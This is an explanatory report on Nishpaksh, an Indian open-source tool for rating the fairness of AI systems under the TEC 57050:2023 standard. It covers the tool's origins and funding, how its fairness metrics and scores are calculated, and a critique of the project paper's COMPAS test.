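# Nishpaksh: IIIT Delhi and TEC's framework for certifying the fairness of AI systems in India

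## What the project is and who runs it

Nishpaksh (Hindi for "impartial") is open-source software for checking whether an AI system gives systematically different results to different groups of people. IIIT Delhi (the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology), a public engineering university, develops it with the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the public body that sets technical standards for India's Department of Telecommunications. In July 2023 TEC issued a voluntary standard, "Fairness Assessment and Rating of Artificial Intelligence Systems" (TEC 57050:2023). Nishpaksh turns that standard into a program that an assessor can run.

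The IndiaAI Mission, the central government's AI programme, funds the project through its Safe and Trusted AI section, which supports responsible AI tools and frameworks. News On AIR, the public broadcaster's news service, reported on 17 October 2024 in *IndiaAI Mission Selects Eight Responsible AI Projects* (2024) that the Mission had chosen eight projects. An annexure from the government's Press Information Bureau lists IIIT Delhi and TEC's project as "Tools for assessing fairness of AI model", under the theme "AI Ethical Certification Framework". The two are to develop a three-step certification process for the Indian context, consisting of a bias risk assessment, work on the metrics and then a bias test. The annexure does not use the name Nishpaksh, but CDO Magazine's list a week later, in *IndiaAI Mission Picks 8 Responsible AI Projects* (2024), does.

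The project covers only part of its theme. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) invited the proposals, and under its *Call for Expression of Interest on Responsible AI* an ethical certification assesses fairness, transparency, accountability and the protection of privacy, but the brief given to IIIT Delhi and TEC covers only fairness. A system could do well on Nishpaksh and still leak its users' personal data or turn people down without giving a reason. Other projects among the eight deal with privacy and explainability, but as separate research, and none of the eight briefs includes combining the results into one certificate. TEC is also working on a standard for the robustness of AI systems, according to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025).

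### Fairness in a loan decision

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. Six hundred men and four hundred women apply, and the model approves 420 of the men (70%) and 200 of the women (50%). Sex is the protected attribute, the characteristic on which the assessor compares results. The men are the privileged group, which the assessor presumes the system favours, and the women are the unprivileged group. The project's own paper, *Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026), codes the privileged group as 1 and the unprivileged group as 0, and subtracts the unprivileged group's rate from the privileged group's. For the bank, that gives 0.20. This difference is a fairness metric, a number that compares results for two groups and has a known ideal value, which is 0 for a difference.

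The assessor assigns the labels before the test, and they may turn out to be wrong. If the model had approved women more often than men, women would still be labelled "unprivileged" and the metric would be negative.

A gap of 0.20 also does not settle whether the bank is treating women unfairly. Perhaps the women who applied had lower incomes on average. Someone who considers income a legitimate reason to refuse a loan will want to compare only the applicants who would have repaid, and the gap among them may be smaller or zero. Others will not accept that comparison as an answer, because they think the difference in incomes is itself a product of discrimination. Different metrics reflect different views on this question, which is a large part of why the TEC standard makes choosing metrics a separate step.

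Some biases in India can be harder to measure than bias by sex. Prakash and colleagues point out that caste, region and economic background can act as proxies for bias in the data used to train models. A bank that has never recorded anyone's caste may still sort applicants by it if its model uses surnames or postal districts. An assessor would need to know the applicants' caste to measure this effect directly, and the bank may not have that data.

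It is easy to confuse the standard, the tool and the certificate. The TEC standard is a written procedure that sets out what an assessor should ask, measure and calculate. It applies to the behaviour of the AI system itself, which is less common than one might expect. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* contrasts it with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, which does not directly address fairness. Our imaginary bank could have exemplary management processes and still have a loan model with a 20-point gap.

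Nishpaksh is the testing tool that carries out the procedure. It takes in the assessor's answers, the bank's data and the model's decisions, and produces scores and a report. A fairness certificate is a statement that the system has met a fairness standard, and some person or body must make that statement and answer for it. This can be the developer, after a self-assessment, or an outside auditor; OpenGov Asia describes the TEC standard as suited to both. In the terms used here, Nishpaksh gives users evidence on which someone might certify the system, though Prakash and colleagues write that users can "obtain fairness certification".

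### From a consultation to a partnership

The project's central measure, a single Fairness Score for AI systems, predates the standard. Avinash Agarwal, a telecommunications official, and two co-authors proposed it in January 2022 in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*. They also proposed a standard procedure under which a designated third-party auditing agency would issue fairness certificates, and they tried the score on models they had trained on biased and unbiased data.

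TEC took up the subject the following month with a letter, dated 22 February 2022, inviting suggestions for a voluntary fairness assessment. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, records that the consultation closed on 8 March. According to Indian Bureaucracy's *TEC initiates fairness assessment of AI/ Machine Learning Systems*, start-ups and small firms would gain credibility if "a neutral government agency such as TEC" assessed and certified their products.

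A draft standard followed on 29 December 2022. The technology industry's association, nasscom (2023), welcomed the attempt at uniform metrics but doubted that one document could serve every sector, since what counts as bias depends on the domain and the use. It asked for worked cases from a few sectors and a trial with the telecom regulator. It also wanted TEC to test the draft on the government's own AI tools, including Digi Yatra, which lets air passengers through checkpoints by face recognition, and the faceless assessment of income tax. It suggested a consumer label based on the fairness score. According to OpenGov Asia, TEC issued the final standard on 7 July 2023. The final title added "and Rating" to the draft's.

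By the summer of 2023 India had a procedure for rating fairness but no software built to carry it out. To get it, TEC signed a memorandum of understanding with IIIT Delhi on 3 November 2023. According to India Education Diary's *Telecommunication Engineering Centre and Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology Forge MoU*, the aims were to develop tools that assess bias risk systematically and to establish a framework for evaluating and certifying the fairness and reliability of AI. Agarwal, then a Deputy Director General at TEC, signed for TEC, and the registrar, Deepika Bhaskar, signed for the institute. IIIT Delhi's director, Ranjan Bose, said that its Centre for Artificial Intelligence would lead the work, and the centre's head, Debarka Sengupta, described academia as TEC's impartial partner.

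TEC also signed a similar memorandum with Amrita University, and *MeitY and DoT working on projects for fair AI development*, a trade-press report from late 2024, also lists the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology in Pune. IIIT Delhi, Amrita and the Defence Institute all later won funding from the IndiaAI Mission. TEC is a named partner in three of the eight projects: the fairness tool, a privacy project that also involves IIIT Delhi, and Amrita's testing framework for large language models.

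### The funding call

MeitY's call opened on 22 December 2023, seven weeks after the memorandum, and closed on 4 February 2024. The memorandum probably helped the two partners, because the evaluation criteria included evidence of earlier successful collaboration between the applicants. The other criteria were conventional ones, such as fit with the call's objectives, innovation, a realistic budget and measurable milestones.

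The call offered grant-in-aid for ten projects and listed ten themes. Academic applicants needed a laboratory of their own and a chief investigator from the regular faculty with experience in responsible AI. The main conditions were these:

- no project could run for more than two years;
- the grantee had to return any money it did not need for the approved purpose;
- it could not hand the work, or the grant, to another institution;
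- a foreign collaborator required IndiaAI's prior approval;
- the institution had to supply its own workstations, servers and laboratory staff.

By the ministry's count, more than 2,000 proposals came in, and eight succeeded. Two of the ten themes, ethical AI frameworks and algorithm fairness tools, ended up with no project. The gap under fairness tools is odd, because a project called "Tools for assessing fairness of AI model" would have fitted there. MeitY's examples for that theme were IBM's AI Fairness 360, Google's What-If Tool and Microsoft's Fairlearn, the same programs with which Prakash and colleagues compare Nishpaksh. Under that theme, nobody would have expected the project to deal with privacy or accountability. The certification theme does suit the other half of the project's brief, which requires a process as well as a program.

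The amount IIIT Delhi and TEC received and the project's end date do not appear to be public. The call states no sum, the annexure lists projects without amounts, and Prakash and colleagues thank IndiaAI for funding without giving a figure. If the work began when the Mission announced its choice, its two-year limit would fall in October 2026, but that start date is a guess. A second round of the same programme opened on 10 December 2024, drew more than 400 proposals and produced five more projects, mostly on deepfakes and the security of generative AI (Press Information Bureau, *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection*, 7 October 2025).

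### The people

The government's list includes institutions but not investigators, so the best guide to who does the work is the 2026 paper, which has three authors.

Ranjitha Prasad is an assistant professor in IIIT Delhi's Department of Electronics and Communication Engineering, according to her entry in IRINS, a directory of Indian researchers. She led the discussions around the 2023 memorandum for the institute. She is also the contact for the institute's IntelliCom Lab, which hosts the project's web page and works on explainable AI, causal inference and federated learning (training one model across many separate stores of data). As a regular faculty member, she meets the call's condition for a chief investigator, though neither the annexure nor the paper gives her that title. Shashank Prakash, the paper's first author, is also at IIIT Delhi.

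Agarwal, the third author, now lists the Department of Telecommunications as his affiliation. He has been involved the longest. He co-wrote the 2022 proposal for the Fairness Score, signed the memorandum for TEC, and then co-wrote the paper that presents the software. That paper cites the 2022 proposal for its scoring formulas. He also co-wrote *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025), which describes the TEC standard as focused on structured data and supervised models (those that learn from labelled examples) and suggests how to extend it to images, text and generative AI.

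Few people can be better placed than this official to say what the formulas are meant to do, and a tool built without anyone from the standard's side might easily have misread them. But the official helped to devise the measure and also to build and present the tool that applies it, and the body that issued the standard is a partner in the software. Anyone judging a Nishpaksh report should therefore not take the paper's favourable account of the tool as an outside opinion, whatever the merits of the work.

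Prasad also advised a smaller project in the same area. For *Fairness and bias in AI/ML systems*, a student report at IIIT Delhi dated 7 December 2024, Raj and Gaur (2024) built a tool that takes a trained model and a dataset and returns a fairness score, using standard metrics such as demographic parity and equal opportunity. The tool clearly resembles Nishpaksh, but there is no mention of Nishpaksh, TEC or IndiaAI in the report's abstract, and the name Nishpaksh was already in print by October 2024. The student tool may have been a forerunner, a side project or just an exercise on a theme that interested Prasad.

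### Release

In June 2025 the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, Kavita Bhatia, announced that four responsible-AI tools, including one for fairness assessment, would go up on AIKosh, the government's platform for AI resources, between September and December. Elets eGov's *India to roll out four responsible AI solutions on AIKosh this September* (2025) reported the plan without naming the tools, so it is only a fair guess that Nishpaksh was one of them. If it was, it came slightly late. Prakash and colleagues posted their paper on 23 January 2026, and the logo file on the AIKosh listing is timestamped 29 January. By 17 November 2026 Nishpaksh had about 1,100 views on AIKosh, many more than any of the other eleven toolkits on the same page, and four downloads. The source code is also on GitHub, so more people may have tried it.

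## How a system is assessed and scored

The TEC standard divides an assessment into three steps: a questionnaire about the risk of bias, the choice of metrics and thresholds, and the bias test. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* describes all three. The two final scores come from the 2022 proposal, *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, which also reports experiments with them on real data.

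### Step one: the bias-risk questionnaire

The assessor first answers questions about where bias could enter the system, and the answers place the system at high, medium or low risk. According to *A five-layer framework for AI governance*, the questions cover the system's components, its data and its type of model. Under the standard, bias has three origins, all of which could affect the bank with the loan model. The bank's records may reflect decades in which branch managers preferred men (pre-existing bias). Its engineers may have picked a training method that works less well for women (technical bias). Or the bank may have built the model on city applicants, then used it in villages (emergent bias).

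The risk level helps to determine what test data the assessor needs, how varied the data must be and how much bias is acceptable. According to BSA (2023), a trade association for software companies, the draft standard's high-risk systems included those that "significantly impact individual's eligibility for certain benefits", so a loan model would probably be high-risk.

These answers are judgements, and in a self-assessment the developer makes them. A developer who wants an easy test has a reason to answer in the system's favour. nasscom raised a different concern, that the notes printed under the draft's checklist could prejudice the auditor.

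### Step two: choosing metrics and thresholds

Next the assessor decides which fairness metrics to calculate and how far each may differ from its ideal value. *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* uses five metrics. In the formulas below, Y is the outcome recorded in the data (1 if favourable, such as a repaid loan), Y′ is the model's prediction, and S is the group (1 for privileged, 0 for unprivileged). For example, P(Y′=1 | S=0, Y=1) is the share of unprivileged people with a favourable recorded outcome for whom the model also predicted a favourable outcome.

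- Statistical parity difference is the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable outcomes: P(Y=1 | S=0) − P(Y=1 | S=1).
- Disparate impact is the ratio of the same two rates: P(Y=1 | S=0) ÷ P(Y=1 | S=1).
- Equal opportunity difference is the gap in true positive rates: P(Y′=1 | S=1, Y=1) − P(Y′=1 | S=0, Y=1).
- Equal mis-opportunity difference is the gap in false positive rates: P(Y′=1 | S=1, Y=0) − P(Y′=1 | S=0, Y=0).
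- Average odds difference is the mean of the last two gaps, with the subtraction the other way round: ½ × {[P(Y′=1 | S=0, Y=1) − P(Y′=1 | S=1, Y=1)] + [P(Y′=1 | S=0, Y=0) − P(Y′=1 | S=1, Y=0)]}.

The ideal value is 1 for disparate impact and 0 for the rest.

Suppose the bank's thousand applicants come from old loan records, so the bank knows that 450 of the 600 men and 240 of the 400 women repaid. The model approves 360 of the men who repaid (80%) and 168 of the women who repaid (70%), so the equal opportunity difference is 0.10. Among those who defaulted, it approves 60 of 150 men (40%) and 32 of 160 women (20%), so the equal mis-opportunity difference is 0.20. The average odds difference is −0.15.

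The 2022 procedure calculates statistical parity difference and disparate impact differently, using the outcomes in the training data rather than the model's decisions. If the training records have the same repayment rates as these applicants (75% for men and 60% for women), the values are −0.15 and 0.80. None of the five metrics measures the 20-point gap in approval rates between men and women. Prakash and colleagues apply both formulas to the model's predictions instead.

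Each metric has drawbacks. Statistical parity does not account for legitimate differences between groups. The example in the 2022 paper is breast cancer, which is more common in women than in men. Equal opportunity requires a lot of labelled historical data, which is a particular problem for lenders because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

Average odds difference is the mean of the true positive gap and the false positive gap, so it adds no information once an assessor has both. It can also mislead when the two gaps have opposite signs, because they cancel out. In one of the 2022 experiments, the true positive gap was −0.077 and the false positive gap was 0.065, but the average was only 0.006 from the ideal value of zero.

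The other decision at this step is the tolerance band. *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* uses ±10% and suggests a narrower band for uses where bias is intolerable and a wider one where it matters little. But it also recommends keeping the band fixed so that people can compare systems, and an assessor can't fully do both. The assessor should choose the band before anyone has seen the results, because otherwise it may be set just wide enough for the system to pass.

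### Step three: the bias test

*A five-layer framework for AI governance* describes the test as having three parts: reviews of the development process, analysis of the metrics, and exploration of scenarios. To explore a scenario, an assessor might resubmit a refused application with only the applicant's sex changed. The standard supplies a template for reporting the outcome.

For the analysis of metrics, the 2022 proposal is the more detailed guide. Its procedure has twelve steps:

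1. Identify the protected attributes.
2. Name the privileged and unprivileged groups for each.
3. Set the tolerance band.
4. Calculate statistical parity difference and disparate impact on the training data, and compare them with the band.
5. Train the system on those data.
6. Run it on a separate test dataset.
7. Calculate the other three metrics on the results, and compare them with the band.
8. Plot all the metrics and see whether every one falls inside the band.
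9. Calculate a Bias Index for each attribute and a Fairness Score for the system.
10. Decide on the certificate.
11. If the developer withholds the training data, skip steps 4 and 5 and record the omission on the certificate.
12. Repeat the assessment periodically, because a system that keeps learning may pick up new biases.

The assessor can substitute other metrics at steps 4 and 7. Step 10, the vaguest, allows certification "based on the above observations" but gives no rule for a system that has a metric outside the band at step 8 and a good score at step 9.

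### The Bias Index and the Fairness Score

There is a reasonable case for combining metrics. A single metric can miss a bias that another would catch, and if every developer picks a favourite, nobody can compare the results. The Bias Index puts the chosen metrics for one protected attribute on a common scale. The assessor takes each metric's distance from its ideal value, squares it, averages the squares and takes the square root. With n metrics M₁ to Mₙ and ideal values M₁′ to Mₙ′:

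Bias Index = √{[(M₁ − M₁′)² + … + (Mₙ − Mₙ′)²] ÷ n}

The Fairness Score treats the Bias Indexes of all m protected attributes in the same way and subtracts the result from 1:

Fairness Score = 1 − √[(BI₁² + … + BIₘ²) ÷ m]

A system with no measured bias has Bias Indexes of 0 and a Fairness Score of 1. The TEC standard now includes both measures, and a study group of the International Telecommunication Union lists them in a draft on evaluating conversational AI.

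The main experiment in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* used the UCI Adult dataset, an extract of 1994 US census data. The task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The privileged groups were white people, men and married people. Agarwal and the two co-authors trained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on 85% of the records and tested it on the other 15%.

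For race, the five metrics in the order above were −0.1019, 0.5990, 0.0052, 0.0443 and −0.0247. Their distances from the ideal are 0.1019, 0.4010, 0.0052, 0.0443 and 0.0247. The squares of these distances average 0.0348, and the square root of that average, 0.1864, is the Bias Index for race. The index was 0.3114 for gender and 0.4948 for marital status. The squares of the three indexes average 0.1255, and the square root of that is 0.3543. Subtracting this from 1 gives a Fairness Score of 0.6457.

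They then repeated the exercise after balancing the data for one attribute at a time, adding synthetic records and dropping real ones until both groups had equal numbers of favourable outcomes. They also tried two other datasets, German Credit, in which people are labelled as good or bad credit risks, and one from an insurer that wanted to know which of its health insurance customers would also buy vehicle insurance.

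| Data | Bias Index, race | Bias Index, gender | Bias Index, marital status | Fairness Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult, original | 0.1864 | 0.3114 | 0.4948 | 0.6457 |
| UCI Adult, balanced for gender | 0.2005 | 0.0449 | 0.4725 | 0.7025 |
| UCI Adult, balanced for race | 0.0487 | 0.3038 | 0.5208 | 0.6508 |
| UCI Adult, balanced for marital status | 0.1646 | 0.0687 | 0.0627 | 0.8909 |
| German Credit, original | – | 0.1037 | – | 0.8963 |
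| German Credit, balanced for gender | – | 0.0864 | – | 0.9136 |
| Health insurance, original | – | 0.1122 | – | 0.8878 |

With a band of ±10%, a system counts as unbiased on an attribute if its Bias Index for that attribute is at most 0.1, and as fair overall if its Fairness Score is at least 0.9. Only the balanced German Credit data pass.

The 2022 paper supports the band by citing the four-fifths rule from the US government's 1978 guidelines on employee selection. Under that rule, a selection process has an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The paper interprets this as a tolerance of 20%. The connection is loose because the American rule concerns one ratio, while the Bias Index averages several metrics. Suppose 10% of men and 7.8% of women have the favourable outcome, and the model's error rates are the same for both.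 Disparate impact is then 0.78, which breaches the four-fifths rule and is well outside a ±10% band around 1, but the Bias Index is 0.099, which is a pass.

### Testing the scores

The health insurance data score 0.8878, below the passing threshold, even though *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* reports no significant gender bias in them. Disparate impact, at 0.7519, accounts for about 98% of the sum of squares in the Bias Index. Without the two metrics calculated on the training data, the score would be 0.991.

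The cause is that few customers of either sex wanted vehicle insurance. The published metrics imply rates of about 13.8% for men and 10.4% for women, a gap of only 3.4 points but a ratio of about 0.75. In the original German Credit data the gap is wider, at 8.5 points, but the ratio is closer to equal, at 0.88, because most people in that dataset are good credit risks. As a result, the dataset in which the experiment confirmed a gender bias has a slightly better Fairness Score than the one in which it found none. Comparing scores across systems therefore requires knowing how common the favourable outcome is in each.

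A model that approved exactly the applicants who went on to repay could also fail. It would have no gap in either error rate, but its training data would still show a statistical parity difference of −0.15 and a disparate impact of 0.80, which alone would lower the Fairness Score to 0.888. As with the applicants' incomes, whether this is a false alarm depends on whether one accepts the difference in repayment as legitimate.

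The reverse problem, a score that improves when the model may be no fairer, is more worrying for a certificate. Balancing the training data brings statistical parity difference to 0 and disparate impact to 1 by construction, so two of the five metrics become ideal regardless of how the model behaves. After the German Credit data were balanced, the true positive gap grew from 0.068 to 0.089 and the false positive gap from 0.133 to 0.167, in absolute value. Yet the score rose from 0.8963 to 0.9136, changing the result from a fail to a pass. The test used only about 150 of the dataset's 1,000 records, so the wider gaps may be due to chance, but they are not evidence of a fairer model. On the UCI Adult data, balancing for race cut the Bias Index for race by almost three-quarters, while the true positive gap rose from almost zero to 0.099.

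Averaging over attributes also allows a system to pass when one attribute fails. A system with Bias Indexes of 0, 0 and 0.17 passes with a Fairness Score of about 0.902, even though the third attribute fails by a wide margin. The UCI Adult data came close to this. With marital status balanced, gender and marital status both passed, race failed at 0.1646, and the overall score was 0.8909, just below the passing threshold.

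Squaring gives a large bias more weight than a plain average would, but the dilution gets worse as the number of attributes grows. The original gender index of 0.3114, alongside nine attributes with no bias, would give a score of just over 0.90. The problem is visible in the separate Bias Indexes, and a certifier could avoid it by requiring every attribute to pass separately. Even then, a bank could treat women fairly on average and each caste fairly on average, but still reject women from one caste far too often. The 2022 paper recommends checking attributes one at a time because testing them in combination is difficult.

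### Who chooses the groups, and who holds the data

The 2022 proposal ends with a warning that whoever selects the protected attributes and privileged groups could manipulate the result. In its UCI Adult experiment, for example, marital status was a protected attribute only because an analysis of the data had revealed a clear bias towards married people. Simply leaving it out would have raised the Fairness Score from 0.6457 to 0.743 for the same model and data.

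The score also depends on which group the assessor labels as privileged, because disparate impact is a ratio and inverts when the groups are swapped. For marital status it was 0.143. If the assessor had labelled unmarried people as privileged, it would have been 7.0, the Bias Index would have risen from 0.49 to 2.70, and the Fairness Score would have been negative. The difference metrics only change sign when the groups are swapped, and squaring removes the sign. An assessor can cause this error unintentionally by guessing wrong about which group a system favours.

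The experiment compared white people with everyone else, so a bias against one minority might not show up in the average for all of them. Agarwal's later paper, *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, criticises "non-white" as a label in image data for much the same reason. In India, a comparison of "general category" applicants with all others would have the same flaw.

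If a developer refuses to hand over the training data, step 11 provides for testing only the outcomes, on a test dataset that is as close to unbiased as possible. The certificate then mentions that statistical parity and disparate impact were not checked. *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* suggests that the law could require developers to share their data in some cases.

Without such a law, developers have a reason to withhold their training data. If the UCI Adult developer had done so and the test results had stayed the same, the Bias Index for race would have fallen from 0.186 to 0.029, changing a clear fail to a comfortable pass, and the Fairness Score would have risen from 0.646 to 0.794. A more balanced test dataset would change these figures, but someone comparing two certificates would still need to know which metrics went into each score.

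## What the Nishpaksh software does and what its test shows

An assessor uses Nishpaksh in a web browser, on screens that follow the TEC standard's three steps. A drop-down panel explains the standard for users who have not read it. Prakash and colleagues describe the program and test it on American data about reoffending.

### The survey

The first screens ask about seven domains:

- **Data:** how the developer collected, labelled and split the data, and whether they carry over historical bias.
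- **Model:** its design, its training objective, its features and any pre-trained parts.
- **Pipeline and infrastructure:** whether test data leaked into training, and whether engineers gave up fairness for speed.
- **Interface and integration:** whether the design puts barriers in the way of some groups.
- **Deployment:** whether the people the system meets in use differ from those in the training data.
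- **Human in the loop:** whether human reviewers reduce the bias or add to it.
- **System level:** gaps in error rates, and bias anywhere in a user's path through the service.

The assessor rates each domain from 1 (very low risk) to 5 (very high). Each question is tagged "process" or "technical" so that the program can weight the two kinds differently in a composite risk score. Prakash and colleagues don't give the weights or explain how the five risk levels translate into the standard's three.

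The guide to the ratings is rough. A team that used standard methods and never thought about bias gets "medium", and a team that worked against bias at every stage gets "very low". These ratings depend on how the developer worked, and hardly at all on what the system decides. A careful team at our imaginary bank might get a low rating for its loan model, even though a wrong refusal would harm an applicant just as much however careful the team was. Another problem is that the worst rating requires "significant disparate error rates", which the assessor does not measure until the last step.

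### Settings, data and metrics

The assessor then enters the type of model and its task, such as classification or regression (predicting a number), and answers questions about its purpose and intended use. At this stage the assessor also selects metrics and thresholds to suit the sector. Prakash and colleagues criticise other toolkits for their generic thresholds, but their paper contains no thresholds for any sector. The bank would still have to decide how large a gap between men and women to accept.

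The user then supplies the model and the data, which must include the recorded outcomes and the protected attributes. The program also checks for proxies, such as a postal district that stands in for caste. The paper does not explain how, but the check presumably needs the protected attribute itself, which the bank may never have recorded.

The program calculates fairness metrics alongside ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy and precision. The fairness metrics include gaps between groups and the Theil index, a measure from economics of how unevenly a benefit is spread across individuals.

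It also puts a 95% confidence interval around its results by bootstrapping. For the bank, the program would draw a thousand applicants at random from the original thousand, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap in approval rates. It would repeat this many times, and the middle 95% of the gaps would form the interval. The bank's gap of 0.20 would have an interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.26. With only a hundred applicants and the same approval rates, the interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.39, so the assessor could say very little about the size of the bias.

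The intervals improve on the 2022 procedure, which had none. But the paper gives no rule for an interval that crosses the edge of the tolerance band. For example, a gap of 0.08 is inside a band of ±0.10, but an interval of 0.02 to 0.14 around it extends past the band. The assessor should choose a rule for such cases, along with the band, before the test.

The program then computes the Bias Index and Fairness Score and writes a report. The report has a summary of the model and its risk category, a table of risk scores, and a detailed section with the survey answers, charts and findings. The survey answers show how the system got its risk category, so the detailed section is the place to start when judging a report.

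### What it runs on, and how it compares

According to IIIT Delhi's project page, Nishpaksh is a Python program that uses two common open-source libraries, scikit-learn for the calculations and Streamlit for the dashboard. It handles only supervised models on tabular data (rows and columns, like the bank's loan records). An assessor can save a session as a file and resume it later. The code is on GitHub and AIKosh.

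Prakash and colleagues' strongest point against AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and the What-If Tool is that none of them follows an Indian standard or produces a report in TEC's format. Some of their other criticisms are less well founded.

They write that AI Fairness 360 relies on IBM's cloud, but its *Getting Started* guide describes an open-source library that users install on their own computers with one command. The confusion may come from the launch paper, *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which lists a website on IBM's hosting service as well as the code on GitHub. Their complaint that the toolkit takes effort to set up is more justified. The metrics work immediately, but some of the bias-reduction algorithms need extra packages, and the toolkit's entry in an OECD catalogue, *AI Fairness 360 (AIF360)*, warns that one of these packages may require developer tools on a Mac or Windows machine.

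They write that Fairlearn mainly supports classification and has no built-in mitigation "beyond reweighting and constraints". But some of the algorithms listed in Fairlearn's *Mitigations* support regression, and an older guide, Fairlearn's *Mitigation*, also has sections on preprocessing (changing the data before training) and postprocessing (adjusting a finished model's decisions). The criticism therefore understates what Fairlearn can do, though "mainly" allows for some support beyond classification.

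Both rivals can also reduce a bias once the user has found it, which Nishpaksh can't do. AIKosh itself lists a separate "Fairness & Bias" toolkit for language models and images, neither of which Nishpaksh covers.

An assessor who already uses AI Fairness 360 could add the Bias Index in a few lines of code. Nishpaksh also provides the survey, the fixed order of work and the report. These may be more useful than another seventy metrics to someone who has to follow the TEC standard.

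### The COMPAS test

Prakash and colleagues presented their test in January 2026 at COMSNETS, a conference on communication systems and networks. The test uses data from COMPAS, a system that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The data are a standard benchmark in research on bias. Arthur, Yussif and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naïve Bayes* that COMPAS wrongly predicted future crime about twice as often for African Americans as for white people.

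The task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The protected attributes were race and sex. For race, white defendants were the privileged group and everyone else was the unprivileged group. For sex, men were the privileged group. The other features were age and the number of earlier offences.

Prakash and colleagues trained three logistic regression models (a simple method that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability). They trained the baseline, which they call fair, under a constraint meant to equalise the groups' rates of positive predictions. A "racial bias" model used race-related features with no constraint, and a "gender bias" model did the same with sex. They then measured all three on data held back from training:

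| Metric | Baseline (fair) | Racial bias model | Gender bias model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 0.187 | 0.106 | −0.287 |
| Normalised disparate impact | 0.753 | 0.368 | −0.699 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.226 | 0.094 | −0.368 |
| Average odds difference | 0.176 | 0.074 | −0.273 |
| Equalized odds | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.273 |

Normalised disparate impact is the ratio of the two groups' rates, minus 1. Equalized odds is the absolute gap in true positive rates plus the absolute gap in false positive rates. The ideal value is 0 in every row.

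The choice of data limits what the test can show. Prakash and colleagues present the tool as sensitive to Indian conditions and useful in telecommunications, but COMPAS has no data on caste or Indian regions and is unrelated to telecommunications. The published results also come only from the last step, so they don't show that the survey or the search for proxies works. The table has no confidence intervals, although the program can calculate them.

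### Checking the table

In Prakash and colleagues' table, the baseline is further from parity than the racial bias model in every row, and about twice as far in most rows. They write, however, that the baseline is the closest of the three to parity.

Perhaps someone swapped the headings of the first two columns. If so, the fair model has the smallest gaps, as the text describes, but it is still a poor example of fairness because the ratio of the two groups' rates is 1.37.

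Alternatively, the columns may measure different attributes. The paper does not specify whether the baseline's 0.187 is a gap between races or between sexes. A constraint that equalised predictions for men and women could easily leave a gap between white defendants and the rest. In that case, the baseline needs two columns, one for race and one for sex, because a gap between races can't serve as a benchmark for how a model treats women.

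The equalized odds row contains a plainer error. It repeats the average odds difference without its sign, and all three values are half what the formula gives. For the baseline, an average odds difference of 0.176 means that the true positive and false positive gaps add up to 0.352. The true positive gap is 0.226, so the false positive gap must be 0.126. Equalized odds should therefore be 0.352, but the table gives 0.176.

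The meaning of a positive prediction is also unclear. Prakash and colleagues code reoffending as 1, but in their formulas, a prediction of 1 is the favourable outcome. They interpret high false negative rates in unprivileged groups as a sign that the models predict too few favourable outcomes for those groups. But if 1 means reoffending, a false negative is a defendant who reoffended after the model predicted they would not, so the error helps the defendant.

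The signs of the results are also odd. The underlying rates can be calculated from the statistical parity difference and the ratio. If 1 means reoffending, the racial bias model predicted it for about 39% of white defendants and 29% of the others, the reverse of the pattern that made COMPAS notorious. The gender bias model predicted reoffending for about 12% of men and 41% of women. A reversed label in the analysis might explain this, but the published figures aren't enough to locate it.

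The paper's biggest omission is that it reports no Bias Index or Fairness Score for any of the models, although the standard exists to produce these numbers. They can be calculated from the table. For the baseline, the squares of the five values average 0.143, and the square root of that is a Bias Index of 0.378. The index is 0.182 for the racial bias model and 0.414 for the gender bias model. All three fail by the 2022 threshold of 0.1, with the racial bias model closest to passing.

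### Two changes to the formulas

Those calculations measure each metric's distance from its ideal value, as *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* does. Prakash and colleagues cite it for their formulas but define the Bias Index as the distance from the baseline model's metrics, so the baseline always scores a perfect 0, however biased it is. The racial bias model scores 0.196 and the gender bias model 0.761.

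Under this definition, a model with no gap of any kind between groups would have a Bias Index of 0.378, the baseline's distance from parity. It would fail and score worse than the racial bias model, which is also penalized for being fairer than the baseline.

Comparing a model with a baseline can show a developer whether a new version treats people differently from the old one. But this comparison is hard to defend as the basis for a certificate, because whoever chooses the baseline can determine the result. If our bank's baseline were an older loan model with the same 20-point gap between men and women, its new model could score close to 0.

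The new definition also gives each model its own Bias Index, while the 2022 version gives one to each protected attribute. But the Fairness Score formula still averages over attributes. Combining the racial and gender bias models in this way gives a Fairness Score of 0.444, which does not describe any deployable system.

The other change inverts the disparate impact ratio. In 2022 it was the unprivileged group's rate divided by the privileged group's, and in 2026 it is the reverse. Suppose a model selects 30% of the unprivileged group and 60% of the privileged group. The old ratio is 0.5, which is 0.5 away from the ideal of 1. The new ratio is 2, which is 1 away. In this example, the same decisions are now twice as far from the ideal, and the squared distance is four times as large.

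Bias against the unprivileged group could never put the old ratio more than 1 away from the ideal, but the new ratio has no such limit. Prakash and colleagues write that normalised disparate impact lies between −1 and 1, but selection rates of 60% and 10% give a ratio of 6 and a normalised value of 5. Even in their own table, this metric accounts for about four-fifths of the baseline's sum of squares.

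How much do these choices matter? The table below recalculates the Bias Index from the published COMPAS figures, changing one thing at a time.

| Method | Baseline (fair) | Racial bias model | Gender bias model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from ideal values, figures as published | 0.378 | 0.182 | 0.414 |
| Same, with equalized odds corrected | 0.402 | 0.191 | 0.465 |
| Same as first row, with the 2022 ratio | 0.258 | 0.144 | 1.073 |
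| Same as first row, with "did not reoffend" as the favourable outcome | 0.187 | 0.097 | 0.316 |
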